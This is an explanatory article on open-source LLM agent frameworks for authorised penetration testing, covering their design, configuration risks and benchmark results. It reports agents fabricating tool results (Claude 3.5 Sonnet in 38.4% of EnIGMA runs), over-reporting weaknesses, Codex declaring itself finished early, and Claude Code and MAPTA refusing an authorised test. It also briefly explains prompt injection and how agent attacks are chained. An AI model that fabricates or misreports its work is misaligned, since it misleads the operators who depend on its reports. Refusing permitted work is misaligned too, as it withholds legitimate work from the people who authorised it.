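# Open-source AI agents for penetration testing: what they can do and how to configure them safely

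## What are open-source offensive security agents?

An open-source offensive security agent is a program, published with its source code, that uses a large language model to find weaknesses in a computer system by attacking it. The operator (the person or team that runs the agent) names a target and a goal. The model picks a security tool, the program runs it, and the model reads the output and picks the next step. This repeats until the agent reaches the goal or a limit stops it. Most makers offer these programs for penetration testing, an established trade, and assume that users know its rules and vocabulary.

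### Penetration tests and red teams

A penetration test, or pentest, is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Without authorisation it would be a crime, since testers use largely the same techniques as criminals. The owner and the testers agree beforehand on the scope, meaning which systems the testers may attack and which actions they may take.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists the phases of a complete test: reconnaissance (learning which machines and services exist), vulnerability scanning, exploitation (using a weakness to get in), privilege escalation (turning a limited account into a powerful one), lateral movement (going from one machine to the next) and reporting. Each phase needs its own expertise, and much of the work is reading one tool's output and deciding how to run the next. This makes testing expensive.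 The security firm Hadrian puts the price of a manual test of a five-machine corporate network at $15,000 to $50,000 (*The AI offensive security boom*, 2026).

In a red team exercise, the testers imitate a particular adversary and try to reach an agreed objective, such as the payroll database. They usually stay hidden so that the owner learns whether the defenders notice. A red team may use only two or three weaknesses, whereas a penetration test should produce a long list of them. AI companies also use the term for attacks on a language model itself to make it misbehave, and some catalogues of "AI hacking tools" include software for that purpose.

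Two other settings come up often in this field. In a capture-the-flag competition (CTF), the organisers hide a short string of text, the flag, inside a deliberately weak system, and players prove they broke in by recovering it. In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its products under published rules.

### The model, the framework and the tools

News reports often treat an offensive agent as a single thing. It has three parts, usually from three different makers.

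A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. It outputs only text, so it cannot scan a network or log in to anything on its own. An agent framework, also called a harness, runs tools on the model's behalf. It gives the model a goal and a list of available tools. When the model's output names a tool and its settings, the framework runs that tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. In *The Rise of AI Pentesting Agents*, Cankurt (2026) uses this ability to act to distinguish an agent from a copilot, which only advises. A framework can be as small as that of hackingBuddyGPT, a research project in which Cankurt counts about fifty lines of code, or it can be a large installation with its own databases, browser and web page for the operator.

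Most of the security tools are ordinary programs that human testers already used. For instance, Nmap lists the services a machine offers to the network, and Metasploit, first released in 2003, is a library of ready-made attacks. In a typical installation, the model runs on its provider's computers, while the framework and the tools run on the operator's, and only the tools interact with the target.

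Results depend on both the model and the framework. VXControl, which makes the PentAGI framework, tested it with and without two features that make other agents plan and supervise the work. Both conditions used Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. VXControl reports on the *PentAGI* project page that the features doubled the quality of the results, while running time and the amount of text processed rose two- to threefold. VXControl was testing its own product, but the model didn't change, so the gain came from the framework. PentesterLab (2026), a training company for testers, similarly concluded from practice that building an AI pentester depends less on one exceptional model than on the infrastructure, constraints and specialist knowledge around it.

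API keys and containers help connect these parts. An API key is a secret string that identifies a customer to a model provider when a program sends a request. Anyone who copies the key can use the model at the customer's expense. A container is a packaged environment that separates a program from the rest of a computer but shares its operating system kernel, the core that controls memory and hardware. Frameworks run their tools in containers partly because the tools come already installed and partly to limit damage. Docker is the usual software for this, and Strix, a framework for testing applications, lists only Docker and a model API key as prerequisites.

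The third is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in late 2024. A small server program publishes a list of tools and the inputs each one takes, and any compatible model client can read the list and call the tools. This common standard saves developers from writing a separate connector for each pairing of framework and tool. According to Hadrian, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had adopted the protocol by mid-2025, and Kali Linux, an operating system for testers, now ships an official MCP package.

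HexStrike AI is an MCP server that exposes more than 150 security tools and leaves the reasoning to an outside client, such as Claude Desktop or Cursor, which the operator connects. Cankurt points out that the server cannot compensate if the connected model reasons badly. The project's description, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source code, also advertises "12+ autonomous AI agents" inside the server. It uses the word "agent" loosely, since the list includes a rate-limit detector and a performance monitor.

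### Why an open framework may need a closed model

"Open source" describes the framework's code, which means others may read it, change it and publish their own version, called a fork. The model it runs on may still be closed. *CAI* (2025), the paper on a framework of the same name from the robot-security firm Alias Robotics, compared open- and closed-weight models and found that a closed one, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did best. That model is now long out of date, but some frameworks still depend on closed models. The current autonomous mode of PentestGPT, the oldest well-known project, works only through a coding agent, either Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

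Most frameworks accept a model that runs on the operator's own machines. Cankurt judges that this keeps sensitive data in-house but reduces capability, "sometimes a lot". A July 2026 IT Brief UK article on another open-source tool describes the same trade-off between control of data and stronger reasoning. However, Cankurt also cites xOffense, a research system in which a mid-sized open-weight model with extra training on security data beat agents running on the much larger GPT-4. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this result provides little evidence about the gap between open-weight models and today's closed ones.

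An operator who relies on a closed model sends the provider whatever the model reads, which may include details of a client's network. The provider can refuse a request, retire the model or close the account, and nobody can inspect the model by reading the framework's code. Operators may also overlook this dependence. Help Net Security reports that one optional component of *PentAGI*, a database of relationships between targets and weaknesses, needs an OpenAI key even when a different provider's model runs the main agents. An operator who chose a local model for confidentiality could therefore still send data to OpenAI by switching the component on.

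### From adviser to team

PentestGPT at first only advised a person, who typed every command and passed the results back. Its repository dates from 27 February 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, although Cankurt places the release late that year. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *PentestGPT*, described splitting the work among three modules so that the model would not lose track of earlier findings. One reasoned about strategy, one wrote out the next step and one condensed tool output.

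During 2024 and 2025, agents began to run the commands themselves. Cankurt cites as examples hackingBuddyGPT and CAI, which Alias Robotics introduced on 11 April 2025. In some set-ups a person approved each step, but often nobody did. Alias Robotics wanted CAI to open bug bounties to people without security training, and reported that non-professionals using it submitted six vulnerabilities in a week.

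Later projects used teams of agents. VXControl put PentAGI on GitHub in early 2025, according to Cyber Security News' report on *PentAGI*. Its orchestrator receives the goal and assigns work to a researcher, a developer and an executor, all of them instances of a language model with different instructions. In Cairn, a more recent project, agents coordinate only through a shared board of findings and intended next steps, without a chain of command or direct messages. Its developers present it as a general problem-solver and say penetration testing is the first field in which they validated it.

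He and colleagues describe much the same progression in the research literature and add a further stage, in which researchers train the model itself instead of changing the framework, as they did in the earlier stages. The training rewards the model whenever an automatic check confirms a success, such as a recovered flag. Of the 81 papers in their survey, 2 date from 2023, 37 from 2025 and 29 from the first half of 2026.

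Older projects have moved in the same direction. PentestGPT's version 1.0, which the software firm DEV.co lists under 24 December 2025, runs a whole test by itself. Help Net Security wrote in August 2026 that "no human sits in the loop." The advisory version is still available as a separate "legacy" mode.

### The main projects

The newest of the well-known frameworks, ARTEX, became public in July 2026, and by November it was prominent enough for Microsoft's global security chief to comment on it, as Marchive (2026) reported in *Test d'intrusion*. CyberStrikeAI drew attention earlier. *Open-source AI is accelerating the weaponization cycle* (Zafar, 2026) describes it as a bundle of more than a hundred offensive tools directed by AI. Cairn comes from a team called Bytex, according to ara.so's third-party guide, *Cairn AI Automated Penetration Testing System* (2026).

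| Project | Maker | First release | Degree of autonomy | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | Gelei Deng and colleagues | February 2023 (repository created) | Runs a whole test unattended; advisory mode still available | Version 1.0 since December 2025; updated June 2026 |
| PentAGI | VXControl | Early 2025 | Unattended; an orchestrator directs specialist agents | Public in April 2026 |
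| CAI | Alias Robotics | April 2025 | Runs commands itself, with or without a person's approval | Version 1.0 since March 2026, with later updates; free and paid editions |
| HexStrike AI | Muhammad Osama | July 2025 (repository created) | Depends on the model client that the operator connects | Public in August 2026 |
| Strix | Strix | August 2025 | Unattended; teams of agents | Public in March 2026; paid platform alongside |
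| CyberStrikeAI | A developer with ties to the Chinese security firm Knownsec 404, according to Hadrian | November 2025 | Runs attack sequences without a person at each step, according to Hadrian | In use by attackers in early 2026; later status unconfirmed |
| Cairn | Bytex | By May 2026 | Unattended; a person can add hints at any time | Public in August 2026 |
| ARTEX | Unconfirmed | July 2026 | Multi-agent, according to Marchive | In the news in November 2026 over malicious use |

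"Autonomous" is mostly the developers' own description of these agents. It means that the program does not wait for a person between steps, regardless of how often it succeeds. Hadrian cites a finer scale, published by Víctor Mayoral Vilches in June 2025, that runs up to level 5, fully unsupervised operation. He placed the tools of that time at level 3 to 4, meaning they could plan and chain known techniques within a defined scope but could not reliably find new kinds of weakness.

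Agents described as "open source" come with different terms of use. PentestGPT's MIT licence and Strix's Apache 2.0 licence both allow commercial use. Alias Robotics calls the free edition of CAI open source on its *CAI* product page but offers it "for research purposes", a narrower grant than the term usually implies. It also sells a commercial edition whose features run at least six months ahead of the free edition's.

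Hadrian catalogued 70 "open-source AI penetration testing tools" as of March 2026 and counted fewer than five from before GPT-4. The catalogue is broader than that label, since it includes language models trained on attack data, aids for reverse-engineering compiled programs, and frameworks for red-teaming language models, which are not necessarily agents that test networks. Cankurt counted only agents and found "39+" in April 2026.

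Hadrian's headline, "Seventy tools in eighteen months", also conflicts with the article's own dates. According to the article, more than 65 tools appeared in the eighteen months after GPT-4's release, which it places in April 2023. That period ended in autumn 2024, before CAI, PentAGI, HexStrike AI, Strix or CyberStrikeAI existed. From April 2023 to March 2026 is nearly three years. Growth was fast over either period, but it is safer to say that Hadrian had found about seventy AI tools for offensive security by March 2026, and that perhaps half or somewhat more were agents in the sense used here.

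### Configuration risk

Configuration risk is harm that follows from how an operator installs, connects and authorises a framework, as distinct from a flaw in the model.

How the framework is installed affects what it could do to the operator's own computer. PentAGI runs its tools in containers, but its installer must be able to control Docker. One way to allow this is to add the user to the computer's "docker" group. VXControl warns that membership is equivalent to full administrator rights and recommends this option only for trusted users in controlled environments. An operator who uses it on an everyday work machine loses part of the isolation that the containers were meant to provide.

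By default, PentestGPT sends its developers usage data, including the type of target, the length of the session and which tools ran. The developers say this data excludes command outputs and credentials, and operators can turn the reporting off. Help Net Security still advises checking the setting before testing a client's system, because a confidentiality agreement may cover even whether and when a test took place.

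Authorisation covers which systems the agent may target, which accounts it may use, and what actions it may take. Strix accepts the scope and exclusions as a file of written instructions, which guides the model's choices but does not enforce the limits. Egress control, a network rule that limits which addresses the program can reach, blocks forbidden connections whatever the model outputs. An operator who relies on the file to block connections has misconfigured the test, even if the model stays within scope.

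A rough way to tell the two kinds of harm apart is to ask whether a better model in the same installation would fix the problem. It would not remove the excess administrator rights or the usage reports, but it might well stop an agent from inventing vulnerabilities.

Some harms have both causes. In prompt injection, someone places text in material the model reads, such as a web page on the target, and the model treats it as an instruction. That susceptibility is a flaw in the model, but whether the injected instruction can expose the operator's passwords depends on what the operator left accessible to the agent. Deliberate crime falls outside the definition because an agent used to commit a crime may be working correctly.

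## How does an agent framework carry out a penetration test?

An agent repeatedly chooses a tool, runs it and reads the output, mostly using tools that human testers already know. According to *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, a November 2026 article from the security consultancy TrustedSec, the main change is in how the first scans are followed up. If a scan finds an exposed file containing a password, the agent can then check whether the password is valid and what it gives access to. Few organisations have paid a person to follow up every odd response from an old or obscure application like this.

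According to TrustedSec, the outcome depends on the model, the framework and the deployment (the particular installation and the networks and accounts it can reach). The framework's name is therefore a poor guide to what a given run can do.

### The loop, step by step

Details differ between projects, but a typical run goes like this:

1. The operator writes down the target and the goal, usually with the scope and any accounts the agent may use.
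2. A planner agent divides the goal into tasks, such as finding out which services a machine offers, and chooses one.
3. The framework starts a worker agent with that task and a list of tools. The worker names a tool and its settings, the framework runs it, and the worker reads the output. This inner loop continues until the worker judges the task finished or reaches a limit.
4. The worker's findings go into a shared record of machines, services, accounts, suspected weaknesses and failed attempts.
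5. The planner reads the record, adds or drops tasks, and chooses the next one.
6. The run ends when the planner judges the goal met, when it has nothing left worth trying, or when the budget of time, money or tool calls runs out.

Frameworks separate the planner from the workers partly to reduce how much text the model must process. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and providers charge by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word. A single scan may return thousands of lines, and an agent that did everything in one long conversation would have to process all the earlier output again at every step. A worker that starts a new conversation reads only what its task requires.

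In *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) call the general pattern "Planner-Executor-Perceptor" and use it to review existing systems. The pattern separates planning, acting and interpreting the results. Some frameworks use a separate agent for each job, while others have one agent do two or all three.

### Who chooses the next task

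The simplest published design to follow is *Cochise*, by Happe and Cito (2026) of TU Wien. They built it to compare models and agent designs under the same conditions, and do not claim it is the best attacker. It has 630 lines of code, compared with about 9,100 in the core of CAI by their count. The operator describes the target in a scenario prompt. A planner keeps a tree-shaped list of tasks. In each round, it reads the tree, a summary of the last task, and a store of findings and compromised accounts. It then picks one task and starts one worker, which the paper calls an executor.

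Cochise starts from an "assumed breach", meaning the worker can already run commands on one Linux machine inside the target network. The experiment tests how far the worker gets from there. It doesn't cover breaking in from outside, for example by deceiving an employee.

PentAGI has more layers. It divides an engagement, which VXControl calls a flow, into tasks, then subtasks, then actions such as a single command or search. The orchestrator first looks for similar past tasks in the framework's memory. It then assigns the researcher agent to study the target, the developer agent to plan the attack and the executor agent to run it. If the optional planning step is turned on, another agent writes three to seven concrete steps before a specialist agent starts a subtask. These steps are meant to keep the specialist from drifting into neighbouring work.

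ARTEX, created by a developer under the pseudonym Autumn-27, also has a planner and workers. According to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), the planner breaks the operator's objective into tasks, workers carry them out with security tools, and the framework records assets, findings and progress in a shared graph. The graph links related entries, such as a machine to the services it runs and a service to the weakness found in it. Operators can choose among models and add tools through MCP.

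Cairn has no permanent planner. Its shared board holds three kinds of entry: facts, which are findings; intents, which are directions that nobody has explored yet; and hints, which are advice from a person. The developers' project page, *Cairn*, lists three types of task, and any worker can receive any of them. A bootstrap task tries to solve the whole problem directly at the start. A reason task reads the entire board, checks whether the goal has been met and, if not, may add new intents. An explore task pursues one intent and reports one fact. A program called the dispatcher hands out the tasks and is the only part that writes to the board.

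Cairn still plans from time to time, but no agent is permanently assigned to planning. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), an investigation for the security firm NorForge, describes the result as a graph that grows from a starting point towards a goal, with some branches that lead nowhere. Several workers can explore different branches at once, whereas Cochise's planner waits for one worker to finish before choosing the next task.

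In its current autonomous mode, PentestGPT has an existing coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, do most of the work. These agents were made for writing software and can already run commands, read the output and try again. PentestGPT adds a fixed order of stages. By default, the stages are reconnaissance, exploitation and a walkthrough. In pentest mode, they are asset discovery, vulnerability identification and a report. Each stage passes its results to the next, and the coding agent chooses what to try within each stage.

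It isn't clear how much of this scaffolding a strong model needs. Happe and Cito ran pilot tests with mini-SWE-agent, a very small framework for software tasks that has no long-term planning. It broke into their practice network but did not go on to compromise it in several stages. They caution that they tried one model with one framework at one point in time, and they expect models to need less scaffolding as they improve. In their own research, simpler frameworks with more capable models gradually replaced complex early ones.

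Weaker models seem to benefit more from planning and supervision. VXControl calls these features essential for models with fewer than 32 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model), based on its test with Qwen3.5-27B. Both are off by default, so an operator who installs PentAGI with a small local model would need to turn them on.

A framework is worth keeping even if its planning components become unnecessary for finding weaknesses. Happe and Cito point out that a framework makes runs comparable, shows what each part of a run cost and gives people a place to log or block actions.

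### Memory

In Cochise, when a worker finishes its task, it returns a summary and the framework discards the rest of its memory, including confused reasoning and outdated observations that could mislead later workers. However, the planner has to connect what the workers report. If a worker omits a detail from both its summary and the store of findings, later workers won't have access to it, although it remains in the log for a human reader.

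Discarding a worker also doesn't undo its changes to the systems it accessed. Files it created remain on the machine, and accounts it locked stay locked. The next worker may therefore encounter changes that its instructions don't explain.

VXControl describes PentAGI as having a working memory for the current task, an episodic memory of past actions and their results, and a long-term store of knowledge and successful approaches. Agents search the long-term store by meaning, so a query about one login page can return notes about a different one. To shorten long conversations, the framework by default keeps the most recent section whole, up to about 50 kilobytes, and condenses older exchanges. It uses the condensed version only if it is smaller.

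Long-term memory may make an agent more efficient, but it may also put client confidentiality at risk. PentAGI saves all commands and their outputs in a database and keeps research results for future use. Unless the operator stores each client's data separately, the model could be given notes from one client's network during another client's test.

Workers in a Cairn project share a board as their memory, and they read the full graph before choosing what to do. ARTEX keeps two kinds of graph, according to myITforum's *ARTEX Explained*. An asset graph records lasting facts about the target, including hosts, services and credentials, while each task has its own exploration graph of goals, intents, observations, findings and hints. The exploration graph closely resembles Cairn's board and shares some of its terms. The older, advisory PentestGPT kept a task tree that a person and the model worked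 through together, and Cochise's planner uses the same format by default.

### Errors

Security tools fail easily, often because of something as simple as a wrong setting or a missing file. Cochise and PentAGI both return the error to a model. In Cochise, the planner and the worker each use a method called Reflexion, in which the model reviews its failed attempt and writes a corrected one. A limit on the number of rounds stops a worker that doesn't succeed.

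If a model in PentAGI fails three times to produce a usable tool call, an agent called the reflector analyses what went wrong and guides it back to making usable calls. With optional supervision turned on, a mentor agent can step in when an agent makes the same call five times, or ten calls in all. The mentor judges whether the work is advancing and suggests another approach. With or without supervision, each agent has a hard limit on tool calls. The default is 100 for the main working agents and 20 for supporting agents, such as the searcher and the planner. When an agent nears its limit, the reflector guides it towards an orderly finish.

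These mechanisms handle failed commands and agents that repeat themselves, but an agent that is confidently wrong is harder to catch. TrustedSec notes that repeated testing improves accuracy when the model uses each response to refine or reject an idea, but not when it repeats the same mistaken assumption. An agent may vary its requests enough to appear to be making progress while it pursues a vulnerability that doesn't exist.

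Other errors cannot be corrected by trying again. An attack can crash the target, and repeated password guesses can lock out real users. Happe and Cito treat such side effects as a basic feature of the problem. Any protection has to come before the action, because the damage has already happened by the time the model receives the message that an account is locked.

### Checking the agent's own findings

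In a capture-the-flag exercise, recovering the flag proves that the attack worked. A real system has no flag, so the agent must judge whether an unusual response indicates a weakness. After an hour of searching for a weakness, a model may report one too readily.

Cairn defines a fact as a "confirmed, objective finding", but the same worker that explores an intent also reports the fact, and none of the three task types is for retesting earlier facts. Every worker reads the same board, so one wrong entry can misdirect all of them. A person who notices the error can add a hint, which the workers see when they next read the board.

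ARTEX appears to have the most explicit checking procedure of the five. SouthStone Publications' *ARTEX AI Penetration Testing Framework Agent* (2026), a commercial guide to version 0.3.15, describes a chain of evidence for each finding that runs from what the agent set out to explore, through the command it ran and the resulting traffic, to proof, verification and a later retest. This would let a client see how the agent reached each finding. The description is promotional, though, and gives no figures on how many false findings the procedure removes.

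PentAGI's mentor judges whether an agent is making progress, not whether its finding is true. To check findings, Cochise relies mainly on its logs, which record the exact text sent to the model, the reply, every command and all the output. A replay tool shows a run again without executing anything. Researchers can use the logs to check a claimed success afterwards, but the logs don't prevent the planner from acting on a false one during the run.

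TrustedSec advises testers not to confuse the number of attempts with the quality of the evidence for the final finding. A long log is proof of effort, but a client needs to see the request and response that demonstrate the weakness, preferably with a second demonstration from a clean start.

### A worked example: the practice shop

Suppose a tester runs a framework built like Cochise against a deliberately vulnerable practice web shop on a closed laboratory network. The tester has hidden a flag in the order record of an invented customer, Dana, and gives the agent an ordinary account belonging to another invented customer, Alex. The agent's goal is to find the flag. The scope text permits testing only the shop, and the budget allows eight tasks.

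The planner reads the goal and the scope. Its record of the shop is still empty, so it assigns a survey as the first task. A worker chooses a scanning tool, but the first attempt fails because a setting is missing. The worker reads the error message, adds the setting and gets its results. Its summary lists a web server, a login page, an old software component and a link to an outside payment company.

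The planner now has three possible leads for the second task. It drops the payment company, which the scope text excludes, and chooses the old component because the scanner labelled it critical. A new worker reads only this task and the relevant findings. It finds that the component's version number matches a known weakness, but that the affected feature is switched off. Two careful tests produce ordinary error pages. The worker reports the weakness as unconfirmed and stops.

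A less capable model might have reported the weakness based on the version number alone, or used up its rounds on small variations of the same test.

For the third task, the planner marks that branch as closed and turns to the customer pages. A third worker logs in as Alex and reads one of Alex's orders. Nothing on the page shows that the shop checked who owned the order, so the worker tests whether the shop verifies only that a visitor is logged in, and not that the order belongs to that visitor. It requests one order from another invented customer, and the shop displays it. The summary describes the result and names the two accounts involved.

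For the fourth task, the planner identifies a route to the goal from that summary. If the tester had set an approval gate for reading other customers' data, the framework would pause here and show the proposed action to a person. The laboratory test has no such gate, so the fourth worker opens Dana's order and reads the flag.

*Fifth task.* The planner could stop now, but the tester's instructions require confirmation. A fifth worker, which has none of the previous worker's conversation, logs in and gets the same result. It then repeats the request without logging in, and the shop rejects it. Together, the results show that the login check works but the ownership check is missing. The planner decides that the goal has been met, with three tasks unused, and the framework writes the report.

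On a live shop, a person would have to decide whether the agent should run the fourth task. The third task might already have produced enough proof, provided both accounts belonged to the testers, and opening a real customer's order could break the law or the agreement with the client. TrustedSec says more generally that the operator has to decide which questions are in scope and how much evidence is enough.

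Happe and Cito's actual practice target, Game of Active Directory (GOAD), is much larger than this shop. It is a deliberately vulnerable imitation of a company network, with five Windows servers in three domains. A domain is a group of computers and accounts that are administered together. In one run they illustrate, the agent exploited a configuration weakness, gained administrator access to the server that controls a domain and then collected the credentials stored on it. The cycle is the same as in the shop, but the record has to cover many machines and accounts, and a discovery in one place may not become useful in another until hours later.

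### The settings that this design creates

Happe and Cito call the framework the natural place to enforce safety constraints because every action passes through it. The framework can log all actions and hold any of them until a person, or a second model acting as a judge, has reviewed it. SouthStone Publications lists interception rules, asset blacklists, behaviour constraints and human approvals among ARTEX's safety controls.

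Agent frameworks differ in where they run commands. Cochise runs on one computer and sends its commands to another inside the test network. The agent therefore can't change its own code or logs, and the test network can stay offline even when the model runs on a provider's servers. For production use, VXControl recommends a similar separation for PentAGI, with the worker containers on a dedicated server. Cairn normally gives each project a container, and an earlier version of its project page, oritera's *Cairn*, listed Docker as a requirement. A newer local mode runs workers directly on the operator's computer, with the operator's permissions and no sandbox (an enclosed environment that limits what a program can reach).

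Spending depends heavily on the model. Over five runs with each, Happe and Cito paid an average of $1.75 an hour for Gemini-3-Flash and $21.35 for Claude-4.7-Opus. Because one call can cost far more than another, limits on rounds or tool calls restrict spending only indirectly.

| Setting | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Model | Which language model plans and interprets results, and which provider, if any, receives the data |
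| Tools | Which programs and connected MCP servers the agent can use |
| Scope text | What the model reads about permitted targets and actions |
| Approval gates | Which actions must wait for a person's consent |
| Place of execution | Which computer or container runs the commands, and so which files and networks they can reach |
| Stored memory | What the framework keeps after a task or test, and which later runs can read it |
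| Console access | Who can direct the agent and read its findings |
| Spending limit | How much time or money, or how many tool calls, a run may use before it stops |

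## How well do these agents perform, and where do they fail?

Published success rates for AI penetration-testing agents range from single digits to 91%. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports both ends of that range, with the 91% for the researchers' own new version of PentestGPT. The agents differ in quality, but much of the spread comes from how the tests vary in the difficulty of the target, how much the researchers tell the agent beforehand, and what they count as a success.

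### What each kind of test measures

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li et al., 2026) sorts existing benchmarks into five types. The table below shows four of them and live networks, which researchers have seldom used. The fifth type isolates one phase of a penetration test, such as privilege escalation, so that developers can see which phase limits an agent's performance.

| Test | The agent's task | A success shows that the agent can | It does not show |
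|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag task | Recover a hidden string from a small, deliberately weak application | Find and use a weakness that certainly exists | Whether the agent would recognise a system that has none |
| Known-weakness task | Exploit a publicly documented flaw, which the instructions sometimes name | Turn public knowledge into a working attack | Whether it can find new flaws |
| Vulnerable practice server | Go from network access to control of one machine | Link several phases of a test | Whether it can move between machines |
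| Simulated company network | Take over several linked machines | Carry passwords and other findings from one machine to the next | How it copes with real users, defenders and thousands of machines |
| Live network | Find and report weaknesses in systems that people use | Produce valid findings in near-normal conditions | What it missed, since nobody has a full list, or how it would do elsewhere |

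Practice targets are built to be broken into, but Deng and colleagues point out that a real system may have no exploitable weakness, or may need a broad search to find one. Persistence therefore helps an agent in a competition, but only wastes money when the system is secure.

A model may also have read the solution during training. Peng and colleagues cite work on EnIGMA, a capture-the-flag agent, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet made up tool results in 38.4% of its runs on one older set of tasks, instead of running the tools. In some cases it produced the answer from memory. To test models on problems they hadn't seen, the security company XBOW paid penetration-testing firms to write 104 original web challenges and kept them secret until their release. Several of the studies below use these challenges. The secrecy protects results only for models trained before the release, although XBOW also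 put marker strings in the files to ask developers to exclude them from training data.

Security knowledge tests are a poor guide to how well these agents perform. According to Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026), models that scored about 70% on the knowledge tests in the CAIBench benchmark scored only roughly 20% to 40% in multi-step scenarios.

The way researchers count attempts can affect an agent's reported success rate as much as the task does. Many count a task as solved if any one of three runs succeeded. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), four models each attacked the same target 100 times, and a Claude Sonnet model got as far as reading the stored credentials in 26 of its runs. If the runs are independent, that agent would succeed at least once in three tries about 59% of the time. The 59% figure is useful to an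 operator who can repeat a test and check each result, while the 26% figure is more relevant to someone who plans to run the agent once.

### Practice servers with known weaknesses

*The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 models released between June 2024 and December 2025. The researchers chose 30 documented weaknesses in free software, each of which lets an attacker run commands on the server, and built ten servers with each weakness. Five of the ten ran one secure service alongside the weak one, and the other five ran three secure services alongside it.

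The agent received only the server's network address and a small set of ordinary tools, including Nmap and Metasploit. It had about 40 minutes or 40 steps to open a command line on the server. A server counted as beaten if one of three attempts worked. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, beating 69.3% of the simpler servers and 68.7% of the busier ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 was close behind. The weakest model beat 12.0% and 10.7%. The extra secure services made little difference to most models.

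The 69.3% figure comes from servers that all had a severe, unpatched flaw and nobody defending them, and the test ended at the first foothold, so it doesn't measure the chance of breaking into any given company server. Luo and colleagues say that a damaging attack would need further steps, and that decoys and active defences would change the results.

The 300 servers also contain only 30 different weaknesses, so a model may fail on ten servers at once if the supplied tools cannot exploit one weakness, and this did happen. Luo and colleagues attribute 46% of failures to the tools, for instance because Metasploit had no ready-made attack for a particular flaw, so even the best score partly reflects the tools supplied. They attribute another 42% to models that used the tools badly. Some models scanned too narrow a range of services and missed the vulnerable one, and others searched Metasploit's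 library with terms so specific that they found nothing.

Good tools can also make up for gaps in a model's training data. Gemini exploited one flaw that became public after its training cutoff, because Metasploit already contained an attack for it. An operator cannot assume that an agent is limited to the flaws covered in its model's training.

Models that did well on LiveBench, a test of general ability, also tended to do well in these penetration tests. The correlation was 0.89 on the simpler servers and 0.83 on the busier ones. General progress in models therefore seems to improve these agents, even without security-specific training.

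### How far one lab's trial carries

Trials of a single framework usually cover far fewer targets. *APT-Agent* (2026) reports that its framework of the same name succeeded in 59 of 70 runs and PentestGPT in 13 of 70, both using GPT-4o. The 70 runs were ten attempts at each of seven services. Repeated attempts make the estimates for those seven services more reliable but don't show how either framework would perform on others. The paper also introduced APT-Agent, so the comparison is not independent.

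Results can vary widely with the target. In *PentestChain* (2026), a framework that runs on free model services confirmed 12 exploits on Metasploitable 2, an old and deliberately weak practice server, and none on a current, hardened Debian Linux host. The hardened host may have had no exploitable weaknesses. But the framework also confirmed none on bWAPP, a deliberately vulnerable web application, so a zero can mean either that the target is secure or that the framework missed a weakness. The trial included one run on each of these two hosts.

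A trial on new targets is more persuasive. Deng and colleagues entered PentestGPT v2, running on Claude Opus 4.1, in a 2025 season of Hack The Box, an online competition whose solutions stay unpublished until the season ends. It completed 10 of 13 machines: all eight rated easy or medium, two of the three rated hard, and neither of the two rated "insane". It ranked in the top 100 of 8,036 active participants.

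Deng and colleagues conclude from the results on the eight easier machines that the system may be ready for typical company targets, which is more than the evidence supports. Testing in a competition makes it unlikely that the system had memorised the answers, but each machine was guaranteed to have a way in and had no real users to disturb.

An organisation that wants to know how well an agent will perform on its own systems would learn more from a small authorised trial on them. The trial should include some known weaknesses and some systems the organisation believes are sound, so that it can count both misses and false alarms.

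### A live network, with ten professionals for comparison

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, ran the most realistic published comparison. They had permission to test a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnetworks. They compared ten professionals, each paid a flat $2,000, with six existing agents and a new framework called ARTEMIS.

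ARTEMIS has a supervisor that can start any number of worker agents, and a separate module that tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. The researchers ran one set-up that used GPT-5 throughout and another that used a mix of supervising models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Claude Sonnet 4 for the workers. They counted only findings from the first ten hours, to match the time the human testers had.

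| Participant | Rank of 15 | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Score | Model cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 13 | 111.4 | – |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2 | 11 | 9 | 95.2 | $59 |
| Second-best professional | 3 | 8 | 8 | 90.0 | – |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 | $18 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 | Not reported |
| Lowest-ranked professional | 13 | 3 | 3 | 25.4 | – |
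| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 | Not reported |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 15 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 | Not reported |

The other three existing agents found nothing because Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task and Incalmo stalled during early reconnaissance. Neither Codex nor CyAgent could sustain ten hours of continuous work. Codex reported that it was finished in under 20 minutes, and CyAgent did so in just under two hours.

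ARTEMIS beat nine of ten professionals in one set-up and five of ten in the other. The score gives more credit for findings that are severe or technically difficult, and for weaknesses that the participant actually exploited. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this scoring departs from normal practice, in which testers look first for what is easiest to exploit. A client who wants the most easily exploited weaknesses fixed might rank the participants differently.

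The paper's summary compares an agent at $18 an hour with a professional at $60. The $18 set-up came seventh, and nearly half its findings were wrong. The set-up that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the professional. Neither set-up's price includes the member of the research team who watched each agent at all times, or the IT employee who monitored the network for trouble. The study shows that an agent can find serious weaknesses for a modest model bill, but not how much an organisation would save if it also paid for proper supervision.

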